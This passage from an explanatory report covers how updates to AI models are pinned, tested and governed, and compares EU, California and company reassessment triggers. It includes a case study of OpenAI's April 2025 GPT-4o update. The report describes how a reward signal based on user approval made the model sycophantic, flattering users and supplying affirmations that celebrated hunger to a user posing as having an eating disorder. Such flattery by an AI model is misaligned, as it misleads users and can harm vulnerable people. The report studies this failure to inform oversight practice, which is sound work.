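*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. They still had to negotiate with the member states.

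### Pinning, notice and retirement

A maker can protect itself by pinning a version, which means asking the supplier for one dated model, such as GPT-4-0613, instead of whichever is newest. The maker's test results then stay relevant until the supplier retires that version. The notice period is the time between the supplier's warning and the retirement.

The notice given before a model is retired has to be longer than the time the product's maker needs to switch. If the maker of the triage assistant takes eight weeks to adapt and test its product with the new model and the assessment takes another 26, the switch takes 34 weeks. With six months' notice, the hospital loses the old model about eight weeks before it can use the new one. The maker could start work when the successor comes out instead of waiting for the notice, or choose a model whose weights it can download and run itself.

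Pinning has the same drawback as freezing, because the maker keeps the old model's faults along with its test results. It may also be incomplete, since a supplier could keep the same weights but change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or the filters that block certain answers.

The maker can check for such changes by sending the same 500 saved cases to the model every day. If the model normally ranks 95 percent of them correctly, the maker would notice a fall to 90 percent on the first day. But a change that affected only one rare condition could go unnoticed for months.

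### Changes that leave the weights alone

Makers and users can also change a system's behaviour without retraining the model, by connecting it to new tools, rewriting its instructions, giving it a memory or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI call the resulting improvements "non-model gains".

These gains can be large. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that uses extra computing when a model answers a question, which let the small model Qwen3-4B perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In 2024 Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger to create Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Evaluators who had tested either model on its own could have underestimated what it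 could do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most added tools and prompts don't extend the limits of what models can do, so fully reassessing a system after every prompt edit would waste a lot of effort.

*Context Scaling* (2026) warns that memory can also cause harm, because false information in a stored summary can carry errors from one session to the next while the weights stay fixed. The Oxford group considers such faults easier to repair than bad learning, because engineers can delete a document but don't know how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from the weights. If the system has already written new summaries based on the false one, engineers have to find and fix those too.

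*Context Scaling* recommends keeping versions of the memory as well as the model, and being able to restore each separately. After an incident, investigators should be able to tell whether a retrieved passage, a tool, a memory or a model update led to the decision. *RADE* (2026) advises developers to keep recent facts and user preferences outside the model, so that they can update this information without changing abilities they have already validated.

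This is good advice for the triage assistant, but the maker would still have to test the combination, because the weights, the prompt and the memory could each pass separately and still produce a bad ranking together. The maker also doesn't control some of the inputs. Freyer and colleagues mention medical systems that search databases such as PubMed, whose contents change as new articles are published.

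### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relates an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

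OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

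The update passed nearly all of OpenAI's checks. Automated evaluations of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the measurements over their impression and released the update.

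A larger A/B test would not have helped, because flattery raises the approval ratings that the test measured. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers were useful because they judged answers by a different standard.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, began restoring the previous version on Monday and took about 24 hours to finish. The rollback was quick, and it was possible only because OpenAI still had the old version. If the model had kept learning from its users since the previous release, there might have been no good version to return to unless engineers had saved one.

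The speed mattered because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million people using it each week. A fault that seriously harmed one in a million of them would harm 500 people.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and to give more weight to its expert testers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future, including their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but the company would still decide for itself whether a tester's impression was serious enough to stop a release.

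### What makes a developer reassess

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that signs must repeat its full risk assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code gives further training, new tools and more computing per answer as examples, so it covers some changes that do not alter the model's weights. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before release.

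California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. UN Regulation 156 similarly lets carmakers judge their own updates, but an authority audits their procedures first.

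Companies have chosen different triggers in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework and Anthropic's October 2024 framework both used "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts improvements in algorithms. Both companies have since published newer versions. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the trigger is whether an update could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability.

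| Rule or framework | Time | Capability or other changes | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | Updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Material change in abilities, tendencies, tools or use | Optional trigger for lighter tests |
| SB 53 | Yearly review of the framework | New or substantially modified model | Applies above 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning |
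| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | Early-warning tests for dangerous abilities | Sixfold increase |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Tests for dangerous abilities | Fourfold increase |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None fixed | Plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold | None fixed |

The flattering update shows how much these triggers can miss. It probably used far less computing power than the original training, and it gave the model no dangerous new ability. A six-month deadline would have come far too late for a fault that lasted days. The code's reference to tendencies is the closest match, but OpenAI would have had to recognise the change before release, and its tests had missed it. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would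 hardly apply to flattery.

Developers can measure compute before training ends, but CERRE (2025) argues that distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), fine-tuning and specialised smaller models can make it a poor guide to risk. Time triggers catch slow changes that nobody thought were important. For the AI Act's high-risk systems, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. Capability triggers are closest to what regulators care about, but they depend on tests that can miss what a model will do with better tools.

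Someone at the company also has to decide whether a trigger applies. The EU code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these duties to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The duties would be most useful if the person who checks an update could stop it without asking the team that wants to release it.

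### Whether rules from cars and medicine fit

The GPT-4o case is a good argument for borrowing safety practices from older industries. The impact assessment in an FDA change plan, for example, must cover changes that do harm only in combination. Releasing the update to 1 percent of users first, and measuring harm as well as satisfaction, might have exposed the flattery before the full release. One model can also be used in many products. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a shared checkpoint can cause related failures across many robots or sites, and recommends that developers treat approval of new versions and the authority to reverse them as part of the safety case.

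Opponents have a strong reply, which is that general-purpose models have no defined use. A car has an operating domain and the eye-disease classifier has a disease to detect, but people use a general-purpose model for help with recipes, contracts and grief. CERRE notes that such systems usually have no initial assessment that sets out an intended purpose, so a regulator has nothing to compare an update with. General-purpose models also have no safety measure equivalent to collisions per million kilometres. A five-month review would delay repairs, including those that prevent misuse. Even a thorough review could miss the most dangerous combination of model and tools, because users can add tools after release.

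The objection is convincing against approving every chatbot update in advance, but much weaker against practices that don't need a defined purpose. A developer can compare each update with several earlier versions, release it in stages, keep the old version ready and record who received which version. Stricter rules can apply to products with a defined purpose, such as the triage assistant, provided the supplier offers pinned versions and enough notice of changes.

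That still leaves people who take a serious problem straight to a chatbot. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. ChatGPT's users added this use themselves, whereas a device maker that wanted to add a use like it would normally have to apply to the regulator first.
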